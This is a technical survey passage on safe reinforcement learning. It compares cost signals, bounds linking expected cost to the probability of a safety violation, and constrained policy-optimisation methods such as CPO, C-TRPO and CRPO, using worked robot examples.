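Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, use this discounted first violation as a training signal even when episodes continue afterwards. Let $h_t = 1$ if $c_t > 0$ and $h_t = 0$ otherwise. Their critic learns a value that satisfies

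$$V_{\text{reach}}^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[h_t + (1-h_t)\,\gamma_c\, V_{\text{reach}}^\pi(s_{t+1})\big],$$

with a value of zero once the episode has ended. The factor $(1-h_t)$ cuts off everything after the first violation. If the first violation comes $k$ steps ahead, the value is $\gamma_c^k$, and if none comes it is zero. *Recovery RL* (2020) had already used the same recursion to estimate the discounted probability of a violation, in episodes that end when one occurs.

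The first-hit value differs from an ordinary cost critic's prediction when the robot stays on a patch. If the robot will spend ten steps there and $\gamma = \gamma_c = 0.9$, the cost critic should predict about 6.5 on entry, while the first-hit value is 1.

At each step, Simsir and colleagues subtract a multiple of $V_{\text{reach}}^\pi(s_{t+1})$ from the reward. The multiple grows when recent episodes exceed the cost limit. Because the penalty applies at every step, repeated violations still matter. They prove that, with an exact critic, the discounted sum of the $V_{\text{reach}}^\pi$ values is at least the discounted number of later violations and at most that number divided by $1 - \gamma_c/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_c = 0.9$, the upper bound is 11 times the lower.

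Simsir and colleagues compared this signal with a standard discounted cost critic on three simulated tasks. When a car robot had to reach goals among hazards, the cost critic led to lower returns and more violations than the first-hit signal. When a point robot ran in a circle, returns were similar and the first-hit version had fewer violations late in training. On a running task with a speed limit, the first-hit version had the lowest cost but earned somewhat less reward. They suggest that the signal helps most when the agent can see a hazard coming and avoid it, and less when unsafe behaviour lasts for many steps.

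These experiments allowed a cost of 25 per episode, so they don't show whether first-hit reachability helps a policy reach its first clean episode. It may not, because the first-hit value doesn't depend on how many violations follow the first. If the robot hits a patch at step 2 in every run, its starting state has a first-hit value of 0.98 (with $\gamma_c = 0.99$) whether it goes on to commit 12 violations or 40, but the cost critic's estimates would differ.

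### When the cost signal fails

The cost gradient depends on differences in cost between episodes. Suppose the robot starts in a patch so large that it can't get out within 100 steps. Every run has a cost of 100, or about 63 with discounting, whatever the robot does. Subtracting the mean cost gives every action a weight of zero, and without a baseline the updates are only noise. The same problem occurs with $\gamma = 1$ when episodes end at the first violation and every run is unsafe.

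Late in training, rare costs make the gradient hard to estimate. Once the robot violates safety in only one episode in a thousand, 82% of batches of 200 episodes contain no cost, so their estimated cost gradient is zero, even though the true derivative in the 100-step example would still be $-100$. Wagner and colleagues suspect that sparse costs and noisy gradients explain part of the gap between their results and near-perfect safety on the harder tasks. Noise seems the more likely cause, because their policy for the point robot's goal task had a safety probability of 0.68. With 20 episodes of 1,000 steps per update, about six would have contained a violation.

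A cost that arrives only at the end of an episode is also hard for a critic to learn from, because the earlier states have no cost. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), which deals with learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, spreads the final cost over the steps that led to it. With a perfect predictor, each step's share equals the increase in the probability of an eventual violation. If that probability starts at 0 and goes to 0.1, 0.3 and then 1 over three steps, the shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The total cost stays the same, so the best policy does too. But the predictor needs both safe and unsafe episodes to learn from. If every recorded episode is unsafe, an accurate predictor would put the probability at 1 from the start, and the shares would not show which steps caused the violation.

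The gradient also fails if the policy never samples an action that lowers the cost. Suppose the robot avoids 12 violations by turning right at the start, but turns right with probability 0.001. If a single logistic weight controls the choice, the derivative of the expected cost is only about $-0.012$, and 82% of batches of 200 contain no right turn. The problem is worse if the robot has to turn right twice and a single right turn leads onto a larger patch, because the samples then mostly make turning right look like a mistake. In such cases, reducing cost is an exploration problem, like finding a distant reward.

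### Indicator costs and graded costs

The examples so far use an indicator cost of 0 or 1. A graded cost varies with how bad or how close the danger is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, contains both kinds. For example, exceeding a speed limit has a binary cost, while the cost in some hazard regions grows as the agent moves deeper. Belzner and Wirsing's definition also allows a cost that reflects severity.

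Grading the cost by depth would help the robot stuck on the large patch, because runs that end nearer the edge would have a lower cost even if the robot never gets out. This cost is zero on every safe step, so $J_c = 0$ still means that violations have probability zero.

Costs that start before a violation are riskier. *AutoCost* (2023) tested

$$c(s_t) = \max\big(d(s_{t-1}) - d(s_t),\, 0\big),$$

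where $d$ is the distance to the nearest hazard. With this cost, CPO quickly reached a policy without violations, but its reward suffered. The paper's other hand-designed costs also failed to combine zero violations with satisfactory reward.

The formula helps explain the loss of reward. A robot that passes a patch safely, approaching from 3 metres to 1 metre before moving away, incurs a cost of 2 for the approach, and the retreat does not reduce it. If the cost limit is zero, every route that brings the robot closer to a patch is infeasible, including safe ones. The formula can also be too lenient. If the distance counts as zero anywhere inside a patch, a robot incurs the same cost for staying there for 50 steps as for one.

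Without the maximum, the positive and negative costs would cancel except for the difference between the starting and final distances. Achiam and colleagues derive a general version of this result for rewards, and it also holds for costs. Adding $\gamma f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)$ to each step's cost, for any bounded function $f$ of the state, changes the expected discounted total by the same amount for every policy. A designer can make $f$ larger near hazards without changing which policies are best, provided that the limit shifts by that amount. This can give a critic an earlier signal of hazards. It cannot help the robot that never leaves its large patch, because policies with equal expected costs before the change still have equal expected costs after it (apart from a small remainder if the episode is cut short).

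The cost can also include predicted danger. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues added to the indicator the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, as predicted by a model they updated during training. They did this to create a margin of safety, and note that it also smooths out sparse constraints. The addition generally improved compliance with the true limit, although CPO came close to complying without it. With a limit of zero, the margin would be harder to justify, since any positive prediction would make a policy infeasible.

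Gao and colleagues use a temporary extra cost to counter their critics' underestimates. The algorithm stores recent unsafe states and adds the extra cost when the agent visits similar ones. This cost depends on the squared distance $l^2$ to each of the nearest stored states through the factor $\xi/(l^2 + \xi)$, with $\xi = 0.001$. An exact match gives a factor of 1, and a distance of 0.1 gives about 0.09, so the extra cost applies mainly near known violations. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations during training, with rewards comparable to those of existing methods. A badly placed extra cost should also do less lasting damage than a fixed graded cost, because its weight shrinks towards zero over successive updates, leaving only the environment's own cost.

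## What a low expected cost implies about the safety probability

The cost gradient lowers the expected cost $J_c$, but the designer of a hard-constrained task wants a high safety probability. An expected cost of exactly zero guarantees a safety probability of one. A small positive expected cost limits the chance of a violation over a short run but implies very little about a long one. If two policies are both unsafe, the one with the lower expected cost may have fewer runs without a violation.

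### Zero cost means certain safety

If costs are non-negative and $\gamma > 0$, then $J_c(\pi) = 0$ exactly when $P_{\text{safe}}(\pi) = 1$, so the hard-constrained problem is equivalent to a CMDP with a cost limit of zero.

If the safety probability is 1, the discounted cost of a trajectory is zero with probability 1, so its expected value is also zero.

Now suppose that $J_c(\pi) = 0$. Because no cost is negative, we can average each step separately:

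$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[c_t] = 0.$$

If the expected discounted cost $\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbb{E}[c_t]$ is zero, every term in the sum is zero, because none is negative. Since $\gamma^t$ is positive, $\mathbb{E}[c_t] = 0$ at every step. Because $c_t$ is non-negative, it is then zero with probability 1, so the probability of a violation at step $t$ is zero. The probability of a violation at one or more steps is at most the sum of these probabilities, so it is also zero.

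The proof requires $\gamma > 0$ and nonnegative costs. With $\gamma = 0$, only the cost at step 0 counts. If costs can be negative, a policy whose total cost is 1 in half of its runs and $-1$ in the other half has an average cost of zero.

The result also doesn't extend to costs that are close to zero. Suppose the robot has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of a violation at every step, with a cost of 1 each time. Then $J_c = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$. But if the robot runs forever, it will eventually violate safety with probability 1 for any positive $\varepsilon$. A bound on the safety probability for small positive costs therefore has to specify a number of steps.

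### Small positive costs

Assume that every violation costs at least $m > 0$, and consider the runs with a violation at or before step $H$. If the violation happens at step $t \le H$, it adds at least $m\gamma^t$ to the discounted cost, and $m\gamma^t \ge m\gamma^H$. All other runs cost at least zero. Therefore $J_c(\pi) \ge m\gamma^H \cdot \mathbb{P}[\text{violation by step } H]$, or

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{violation by step } H] \le \frac{J_c(\pi)}{m\,\gamma^H}.$$

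With $m = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $J_c = 0.01$, the chance of a violation by step 100 is at most $0.01/0.366$, or about 2.7%. By step 1,000 the bound is 232, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound stops being useful at about step 458, where $\gamma^H$ falls below 0.01.

We can't improve this bound without further assumptions, because a policy with a single violation at step 100 in 2.7% of its runs has an expected cost of 0.01 and reaches the bound exactly. The robot with independent violations also has an expected cost of 0.01 when $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, but its chance of a violation is below the bound, at 1.0% by step 100 and 9.5% by step 1,000.

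The expected cost also gives a lower bound on the chance of a violation. If the episode ends at step 100 and no step costs more than 1, an unsafe run has a discounted cost of at most about 64. An expected cost of 0.01 then implies that the chance of a violation is at least $0.01/64$, or 0.016%. The same expected cost is therefore compatible with any chance of a violation between 0.016% and 2.7%, a factor of about 174.

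The bound can fail for graded costs because it requires a positive minimum cost $m$ per violation. If the cost is the robot's depth inside a patch in metres, a policy that enters a patch by a millimetre once in every run has an expected cost of at most 0.001 and a safety probability of zero. Violations here can have arbitrarily small costs, so no positive $m$ exists. The equivalence at zero still holds. Adding a fixed positive cost to every violation would restore the bound.

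### The average share of safe steps

For fixed-length episodes, we can avoid the factor $\gamma^H$ by not discounting. If each unsafe step costs 1, the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of them. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a conservative approximation. They credit it to earlier work in control theory, where researchers used it because a limit on the probability is hard to handle directly.

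Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, turn the inequality into a training constraint. Let an episode have $T+1$ steps, numbered from 0 to $T$. If the average share of safe steps is at least

$$1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1},$$

then the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and the safety probability is at least $1-\delta$. Over 100 steps with $\delta = 0.05$, the required share is 0.9995. This allows one unsafe step in every 20 episodes.

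The requirement allows an average of one unsafe step per 20 episodes. If violations are independent, this is almost exactly right for a 95% safety target, because a 100-step episode is then safe with probability $0.9995^{100} \approx 0.951$. If violations come in groups of ten, the requirement is much too strict, because it allows only one unsafe episode in 200, so the policy has to be 99.5% safe.

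The usual benchmark limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is far too loose to guarantee any minimum probability of safety. Guaranteeing a 95% probability would require a limit of 0.05 unsafe steps in 1,000, which is 500 times smaller.

A limit this strict may be impossible to meet. Paternain and colleagues prove that it is achievable if some policy has a safety probability of at least $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, which is 0.9995 in the example. Suppose instead that the floor is slippery and even the best policy slides into a patch in 1% of runs and stays there for 50 of the 100 steps. Its safety probability is 0.99, which is above 0.95, but its average share of safe steps is 0.995, so it and every other policy fail the constraint.

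The average share of safe steps can also show that a policy is not safe enough. A policy that is safe with probability $1-\delta$ has an average share of at least $1-\delta$, because its fully safe runs alone contribute that much. Chen and colleagues use this bound to show that the set of $(1-\delta)$-safe policies lies between two sets defined by average shares. In the 100-step example, a policy with a share below 0.95 is not 95% safe, and one with a share of at least 0.9995 is. A policy with a share between these values may or may not be 95% safe.

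### Discounted versions of the guarantee

Paternain and colleagues also treat tasks that continue indefinitely, with discounting. In the notation used here, their condition is

$$J_c(\pi) \le \delta\,\gamma^{H},$$

with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, and it guarantees a safety probability of at least $1-\delta$ up to step $H$. This is the bound for small costs with $m = 1$, rearranged. They point out that $H$ can be as large as the designer likes, provided that safe enough policies exist. The price is steep, however. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.018 for $H = 100$ and about 0.000002 for $H = 1{,}000$.

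*Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) restates the result for systems that the experimenter can't reset between runs. Its constant appears to contain a misprint. For $H = 100$, it would allow a discounted cost of about 5 instead of 0.018, so a policy with one violation at the start of every run would satisfy the bound.

Mestres and colleagues combine discounting with episodes of fixed length. They subtract $\delta/(T+1)$ from the cost of every step, so a safe step has a slightly negative cost, and require the expected discounted total to be at most zero. (Because of the negative costs, a limit of zero is not a hard constraint here.) Without discounting, this is the condition on the share of safe steps. With discounting, they prove the weaker guarantee

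$$P_{\text{safe}}(\pi) \ge 1 - \delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

The constraint limits the expected discounted number of unsafe steps to $\frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_t \gamma^t$. Dividing by $\gamma^T$, the smallest weight of any step, limits the expected undiscounted number to $\delta\,\kappa(\gamma)$, and therefore also the probability of a violation.

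For 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 1.7, so a designer who asks for at most a 5% chance of a violation is only guaranteed a chance of at most 8.6%. The humanoid robot's episodes last 500 steps, for which $\kappa$ would be about 30 at the same $\gamma$, so any $\delta$ above 0.033 would give no guarantee. Dividing the amount subtracted at each step by $\kappa$ restores the original guarantee, but makes the constraint stricter.

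They accept the weaker guarantee because training worked better in practice with $\gamma < 1$ and a smoothed version of the cost. The smoothed cost is higher for safe steps near the edge of the safe set, which encourages the robot to stay away from the edge. It is never lower than the original cost, so the guarantee still holds. They also report that the guarantee is loose compared with the safety their policies achieved.

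### How much reward the stricter constraint can lose

The condition on the share of safe steps excludes some policies that are safe enough, and one of them might have earned the most reward. Chen and colleagues bound this loss. Let $R_{\text{prob}}$ be the best expected reward among policies with a safety probability of at least $1-\delta$, and let $R_{\text{share}}$ be the best among policies with an average share of safe steps of at least $1 - \delta/(T+1)$. Their theorem is

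$$R_{\text{share}} \;\le\; R_{\text{prob}} \;\le\; R_{\text{share}} + \lambda^\star\,\frac{\delta\,T}{T+1}.$$

Here $\lambda^\star$ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the stricter problem. It measures how fast the best attainable reward rises as the required share of safe steps falls.

The left inequality holds because every policy that meets the stricter constraint is also $(1-\delta)$-safe. The right one comes from relaxing the required share from $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to $1-\delta$. Every $(1-\delta)$-safe policy meets the relaxed requirement, so the best reward under it is at least $R_{\text{prob}}$. Relaxing the requirement brings diminishing returns, so lowering it by $\delta T/(T+1)$ raises the best reward by at most $\lambda^\star$ times that amount. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent every policy. Neural networks can only approximate them, so for these the bound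 needs a small extra term.

In the 100-step example, the relaxation raises the allowed number of unsafe steps per episode from 0.05 to 5. If each additional unsafe step would initially add 2 units of reward, the stricter constraint reduces the reward by at most $4.95 \times 2 = 9.9$ units. The true reduction may be much smaller, or zero.

The factor of $\delta$ in the bound does not guarantee that the loss vanishes as the safety requirement approaches certainty, because $\lambda^\star$ also depends on $\delta$, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and could grow as $\delta$ shrinks. The usual theory of the multiplier also assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and no such policy can exist at $\delta = 0$. The two problems are still equivalent at $\delta = 0$, simply because both then require every step to be safe.

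The difference in experiments was larger than the theorem can explain. In the lunar-lander task, with a target of 95% safety, policies trained with a cumulative constraint were safe in 89.0% of evaluations. SPG-REINFORCE reached 93.3% with a similar return, and SPG-Actor-Critic reached 95.3%. In the Safety Gym task where a car drives to a series of goals, the cumulative constraint gave a return of 7.9 and 89% safety, compared with 14.6 and 99% for SPG-Actor-Critic.

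The paper attributes the Safety Gym results to the theorem. But under the theorem, a policy that meets the stricter constraint gives up reward and is at least as safe as required. Lander policies that are safe 89% of the time can't have met a constraint that guarantees 95%. Either the limit in training was looser, or the algorithm failed to satisfy it. The Safety Gym comparison also uses two different learning algorithms, so the choice of constraint may account for only part of the gap.

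### Charging only for the first violation

A designer can make the expected cost equal the probability of a violation by changing the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this with two special states. When the robot becomes unsafe, it moves to an entry state with a cost of 1. Whatever it does next, it then moves to an absorbing state, which has zero cost and which it can never leave.

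Each run then pays the cost at most once. Without discounting, the expected cost up to step $h$ is exactly $p_h$, the probability of a violation by step $h$. With discounting,

$$J_c(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,p_h.$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^h$ add up to 1, so $J_c$ is an average of the violation probabilities over all horizons. With $\gamma = 0.99$, horizons shorter than 100 steps have 63% of the weight.

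A limit of $J_c \le 0.05$ therefore means an average violation probability of at most 5%, but the probability over a particular horizon can be higher, up to 13.7% by step 100. A policy that violates safety at step 299 of every run also satisfies the limit, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05.

Absorbing states suit tasks where a violation ends the run, such as when a walking robot falls over. For a wheeled robot that can keep driving after a violation, the designer could instead record in the state whether a violation has already occurred, and assign a cost only to the first one. The robot then continues to earn reward, and the expected cost has the same meaning as with an absorbing state.

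Both versions discard the number of violations, so when every run is unsafe, the undiscounted cost is no better a training signal than the safety probability.

### When the cheaper policy is less safe

Suppose the robot has only two routes to the charging point. One always takes it across a narrow dangerous strip for one step. The other runs along a ledge, where the robot slips in a fifth of its runs and then spends ten steps on a patch. The table compares these routes without discounting, and then compares two policies that differ in when a single violation occurs.

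| Policy | $\gamma$ | Expected cost | Safety probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strip: one violation in every episode | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ledge: ten violations in a fifth of episodes | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| One violation at step 200 of every episode | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0 |
| One violation at step 10 in a fifth of episodes | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.8 |

The strip has half the expected cost of the ledge, but the robot commits a violation on every run on the strip. If only the first violation in each run counts, the ledge's expected cost is 0.2 and the strip's is still 1, so the ledge correctly ranks as safer.

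Counting only the first violation does not correct the other pair of policies, in which no run has more than one violation. A certain violation at step 200 has an expected cost of $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, while a 20% chance of one at step 10 has an expected cost of $0.2 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.18$. The less safe policy has the lower expected cost because discounting reduces the cost of later violations. With $\gamma = 1$, the expected costs are 1 and 0.2. To rule out both kinds of reversal, the designer has to count only the first violation and stop discounting, which makes the expected cost equal to the probability of a violation.

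If one policy's expected cost is far enough below another's, it must also be safer. In an episode of 100 steps with a cost of 0 or 1 at each step and no discounting, the probability of at least one violation lies between $J_c/100$ and $J_c$, so a policy with less than a hundredth of another's expected cost must have a higher safety probability. Reducing the expected number of violations from 10 to 0.05 therefore always raises the safety probability, but reducing it from 2 to 1 may lower it.

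Policies with equal expected costs can also differ in their safety probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares two policies in a small problem where going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only expected damage is limited, to $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time, and the damage varies widely between episodes.

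The paper treats this variability as a safety problem, which it is for large amounts of damage. With $c = 5$, both policies have an expected damage of 5, but about a third of the random policy's episodes exceed it. The random policy is still better by the safety probability, because a sixth of its episodes have no damage, while the other policy always causes some.

### Cost as a starting point and as a final objective

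At the start of training, when the safety probability is zero, these reversals do no immediate harm because the probability cannot fall any further. They are also harmless later if training can reduce the cost to zero. The safety probability may fall along the way, but it must be 1 once the cost reaches zero.

The danger is that the expected cost stops falling while it is still positive. In the example with two routes, no policy has zero cost. A robot that minimises the expected number of violations always crosses the strip, so its safety probability stays at zero, although 0.8 is possible. More training wouldn't help, because taking the ledge more often raises the expected cost. A designer who wants runs without violations has to change the objective.

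A positive cost limit can have a similar effect even when a perfectly safe policy exists. Once the policy meets the limit, the constraint does not require the algorithm to reduce violations further. To keep the chance of a violation by step 100 below 5% with $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit would have to be about 0.018.

For a trained policy, counting clean runs is simpler than estimating such a small cost. If the true safety probability were below 0.95, 59 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The same test works for episodes of 1,000 steps, where the discounted cost would have to be below 0.000002 to give the same assurance.

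## Updating on cost alone while the cost limit is exceeded

The simplest way to use the cost gradient is to ignore reward until the policy meets the cost limit, then start optimising reward. Several algorithms do this. They usually reduce the cost, but the agent may meet the limit by avoiding the places where it could have earned reward.

### Feasibility first, then reward

A long-standing method for constrained optimisation has two phases. The first searches for any feasible point by minimising the total constraint violation. The second starts from that point and improves the objective while staying feasible. The textbook example is the simplex method for linear programs, which first solves an auxiliary problem that minimises the total violation if it has no feasible starting point.

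Classical interior-point methods need phase one because they have to start strictly inside the feasible set. For a CMDP, such a method would maximise

$$J_r(\pi) + \mu \log\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big),$$

with a small positive weight $\mu$ that it gradually reduces. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, which keeps the policy inside. For a policy that exceeds the limit, the logarithm is undefined. When $d = 0$ it is undefined for every policy, because costs are never negative, so a hard constraint rules out this kind of method altogether.

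The two phases still make sense with a limit of zero. But a reinforcement learning algorithm has only noisy estimates of the cost, so a feasible policy may become infeasible again after a bad update. The algorithm must therefore be able to return to phase one at any time.

### CPO and its recovery step

In CPO, each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that lie in the trust region and have a predicted cost within the limit. For a neural network, Achiam and colleagues solve an approximation. Let $x$ be the change in the weights, let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of $J_r$ and $J_c$, and let $F$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, which describes how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities. The normal update is then

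$$\max_x\; g_r^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + g_c^\top x \le d, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top F x \le \delta.$$

The solution points in the direction $F^{-1}(g_r - \lambda g_c)$. If the best step for reward alone already satisfies the cost constraint, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, CPO sets $\lambda$ so that the step just satisfies the constraint. CPO computes this multiplier from scratch at every update, while multiplier methods carry theirs over from one update to the next.

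The normal update has no solution if the cost is too far above the limit. To find out, we can ask how much any step in the trust region could reduce the predicted cost. The best step for this purpose is

$$x_{\text{rec}} = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;F^{-1} g_c, \qquad s = g_c^\top F^{-1} g_c,$$

and it reduces the predicted cost by $\sqrt{2\delta s}$. So if

$$J_c(\pi_k) - d > \sqrt{2\delta s},$$

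no step in the trust region is predicted to reach the limit, and CPO takes $x_{\text{rec}}$ itself. This is the recovery step. (The paper's appendix has $\delta$ where this test has $2\delta$, because it writes the trust region without the factor of one half.)

The vector $F^{-1} g_c$ is the natural gradient of the cost. It gives the direction of steepest change when we measure the length of a step by KL divergence rather than by the change in the weights. Suppose two weights have the same cost gradient, but $F$ is diagonal with an entry of 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The natural gradient moves the first weight a hundredth as far as the second, because a small change in the first weight alters the robot's behaviour a good deal. The square root in $x_{\text{rec}}$ scales the step so that it ends on the edge of the trust region.

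Recovery is also the limiting case of the normal update. As the excess cost approaches $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, $\lambda$ grows without bound and the normal step's direction approaches that of $x_{\text{rec}}$. A backtracking line search then shortens either kind of step until the estimates from the sampled data also satisfy the constraints.

### Recovery in the 100-step example

The policy in the earlier example is safe at each of 100 steps with probability $q = 0.9$. Here the limit is 2.5 expected violations, the same 2.5% as in the benchmarks, and $\delta = 0.01$. If a single logistic weight controls $q$, the undiscounted cost gradient is $-100\,q(1-q)$ and $F$ is $q(1-q)$, so the largest predicted reduction is $100\sqrt{2\delta\,q(1-q)}$. With exact gradients, training begins as follows.

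| Recovery steps so far | Expected violations | Excess over the limit | Largest predicted reduction | Next update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 4.2 | recovery |
| 1 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | recovery |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | normal |

The third update can meet the limit with 47% of the largest predicted cost reduction. If the policy had many weights, up to 88% of the step's length could go in directions that raise reward without changing the cost (since $0.47^2 + 0.88^2 \approx 1$). CPO thus resumes optimising reward while the policy is still infeasible.

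With a limit of zero, CPO takes a third recovery step, which brings the expected violations to 1.8. The largest predicted reduction from there is 1.9, which would be enough to reach zero if the prediction were accurate. However, the prediction is linear and the true cost levels off as $q$ approaches 1, so a step predicted to reach exactly zero leaves about 0.67 violations. A line search that requires an estimated cost of zero would reject this step and every shorter one. For training to continue, the implementation has to accept steps that reduce the cost without reaching zero.

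Achiam and colleagues introduced recovery for policies that become infeasible after a bad step, and the limits in their experiments were all positive. If the limit is zero and the starting policy is unsafe, recovery may become the usual update. Wagner and colleagues measured the angles between policy updates and reward gradients on a task in which a car drives in a circle. Most of CPO's updates were at 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient, and they infer from this that CPO spent considerable time in recovery.

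The test for leaving recovery also depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient. On the more complex simulated robots, Achiam and colleagues found that cost advantages that gave full weight to distant costs greatly overestimated the gradient's size, and CPO then took unsafe steps. An overestimate inflates the predicted reduction in cost, so CPO leaves recovery too early and devotes too much of each step to reward.

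### A barrier inside the feasible set

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, address a different weakness of CPO. The cost constraint does not affect the normal update until the policy is close to the limit, and in practice the cost then tends to overshoot and oscillate. Their algorithm C-TRPO builds the limit into the trust region by adding a barrier to the KL divergence.

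Let $m = d - J_c(\pi_k)$ be the current margin below the limit, and let $a$ be the predicted increase in cost. In the version they used for their experiments, the added term is

$$w\left[(m-a)\log\frac{m-a}{m} + a\right],$$

where $w$ is a weight, and the term is infinite if $a > m$. The sum of the KL divergence and this term must be at most $\delta$. For small changes the term is about $w a^2/(2m)$, so the same change in cost uses up more of the trust region when the margin is smaller. With $w = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a single update can raise the cost by at most 0.31 when the margin is 5, and by at most 0.10 when the margin is 0.5. Near the limit, the updates therefore run mostly parallel to it.

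C-TRPO still needs a recovery step because the starting policy may be unsafe, and estimation errors can push a safe policy over the limit later. In both cases the margin is negative and the formula is undefined, so C-TRPO drops the barrier and takes the same cost-only step as CPO.

A policy that starts out unsafe can also get stuck just after it becomes feasible, because the barrier restricts reductions in cost as well as increases. If recovery ends with a margin of 0.0001, the next update must change the cost by less than 0.004 in either direction. Milosevic and colleagues therefore continue recovery until the cost falls to a set fraction of the limit. They used 80% in their experiments, which is a cost of 20 with the usual limit of 25.

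C-TRPO's safety theorem shows that a policy that starts in the feasible set never leaves it, assuming exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a policy class that can represent every policy. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with positive limits, C-TRPO earned returns close to those of the leading algorithms. Its final cost, averaged across tasks, was below the limit, while CPO's was not. Its cost regret (the sum, over all training updates, of the amount by which the cost exceeded the limit) was clearly lower than that of the other algorithms with high returns. Tests that removed one component at a time suggest that the barrier and the longer recovery both helped.

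Little of this applies when the limit is zero. The margin is then never positive, so the barrier is never used, and 80% of the limit is also zero. C-TRPO ignores reward at every update until the estimated cost is exactly zero, whereas CPO at least checks whether the limit can be reached within the trust region.

### Switching with a tolerance

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses a simpler rule. At each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's expected cost and compares it with $d + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance. If the estimate is at most $d + \eta$, the algorithm records the policy in a set $\mathcal{N}_0$ and takes one ordinary step to raise reward. If the estimate is higher, it takes one step to lower cost. With several constraints, this step may target any one that the policy violates. Either kind of step can use any policy-gradient method.

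At the end, the algorithm returns a policy drawn uniformly at random from $\mathcal{N}_0$. Returning the last policy would be risky because the algorithm may still be correcting it.

Each CRPO step updates the policy on either reward alone or cost alone. In the 100-step example with a limit of 2.5 and $\eta = 0.1$, CRPO would still update on cost alone at 3.8 expected violations, where CPO can already use most of its step to improve reward. Just below the threshold of 2.6, CRPO would update on reward alone. The policy therefore tends to move back and forth across the threshold.

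This simple rule has a strong convergence theorem. It assumes finite sets of states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$, a softmax policy with a separate weight for each state and action, and natural-gradient steps. The starting policy can be anything. After $T$ updates, with a suitable step size and tolerance, the returned policy satisfies, with high probability,

$$J_r(\pi^\star) - \mathbb{E}[J_r(\pi_{\text{out}})] \le \frac{C\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[J_c(\pi_{\text{out}})] - d \le \frac{C\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}.$$

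Here $\pi^\star$ is the best feasible policy, $C$ is a constant, and the expectations are over the random choice from $\mathcal{N}_0$. The tolerance must shrink at the same rate, $1/\sqrt{T}$. The theorem also requires accurate estimates of the value functions, so the work needed to evaluate each policy grows roughly in proportion to $T$.

The algorithm cannot keep taking cost steps forever. Whenever it takes one, the current policy's cost exceeds that of $\pi^\star$ by at least about $\eta$, so a small natural-gradient step that lowers the cost also reduces the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^\star$. This divergence can't fall below zero. Xu and colleagues show that either $\mathcal{N}_0$ ends up containing many policies, or the policies in it are on average at least as good as $\pi^\star$.

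For a hard constraint, the theorem guarantees only that the expected cost tends to zero as $T$ grows. The bound is also very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, it equals $20{,}000/\sqrt{T}$. It would take about 1.2 trillion updates to guarantee a discounted cost of at most 0.018, which is low enough to ensure 95% safety over 100 steps. After 1,000 updates the bound is 632, but the discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy if each step costs at most 1.

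A second theorem covers two-layer neural networks. It has an additional error term that scales as the network's width to the power $-1/8$, so halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. The theorem assumes that such networks can represent the value functions well, that the visited states are sufficiently spread out, and that large estimation errors are rare.

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two constraints. The costs fell below their limits much faster than with a multiplier method, and the results changed little over a wide range of $\eta$. Both tasks are much simpler than navigation among hazards, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well the rule handles frequent violations in that setting.

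### Combining the two gradients

When CRPO alternates between reward and cost steps, each step may undo the one before it. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) proposes PCRPO, a softer form of switching that can use the reward and cost gradients in one update. A slack setting controls how much the updates emphasise safety.

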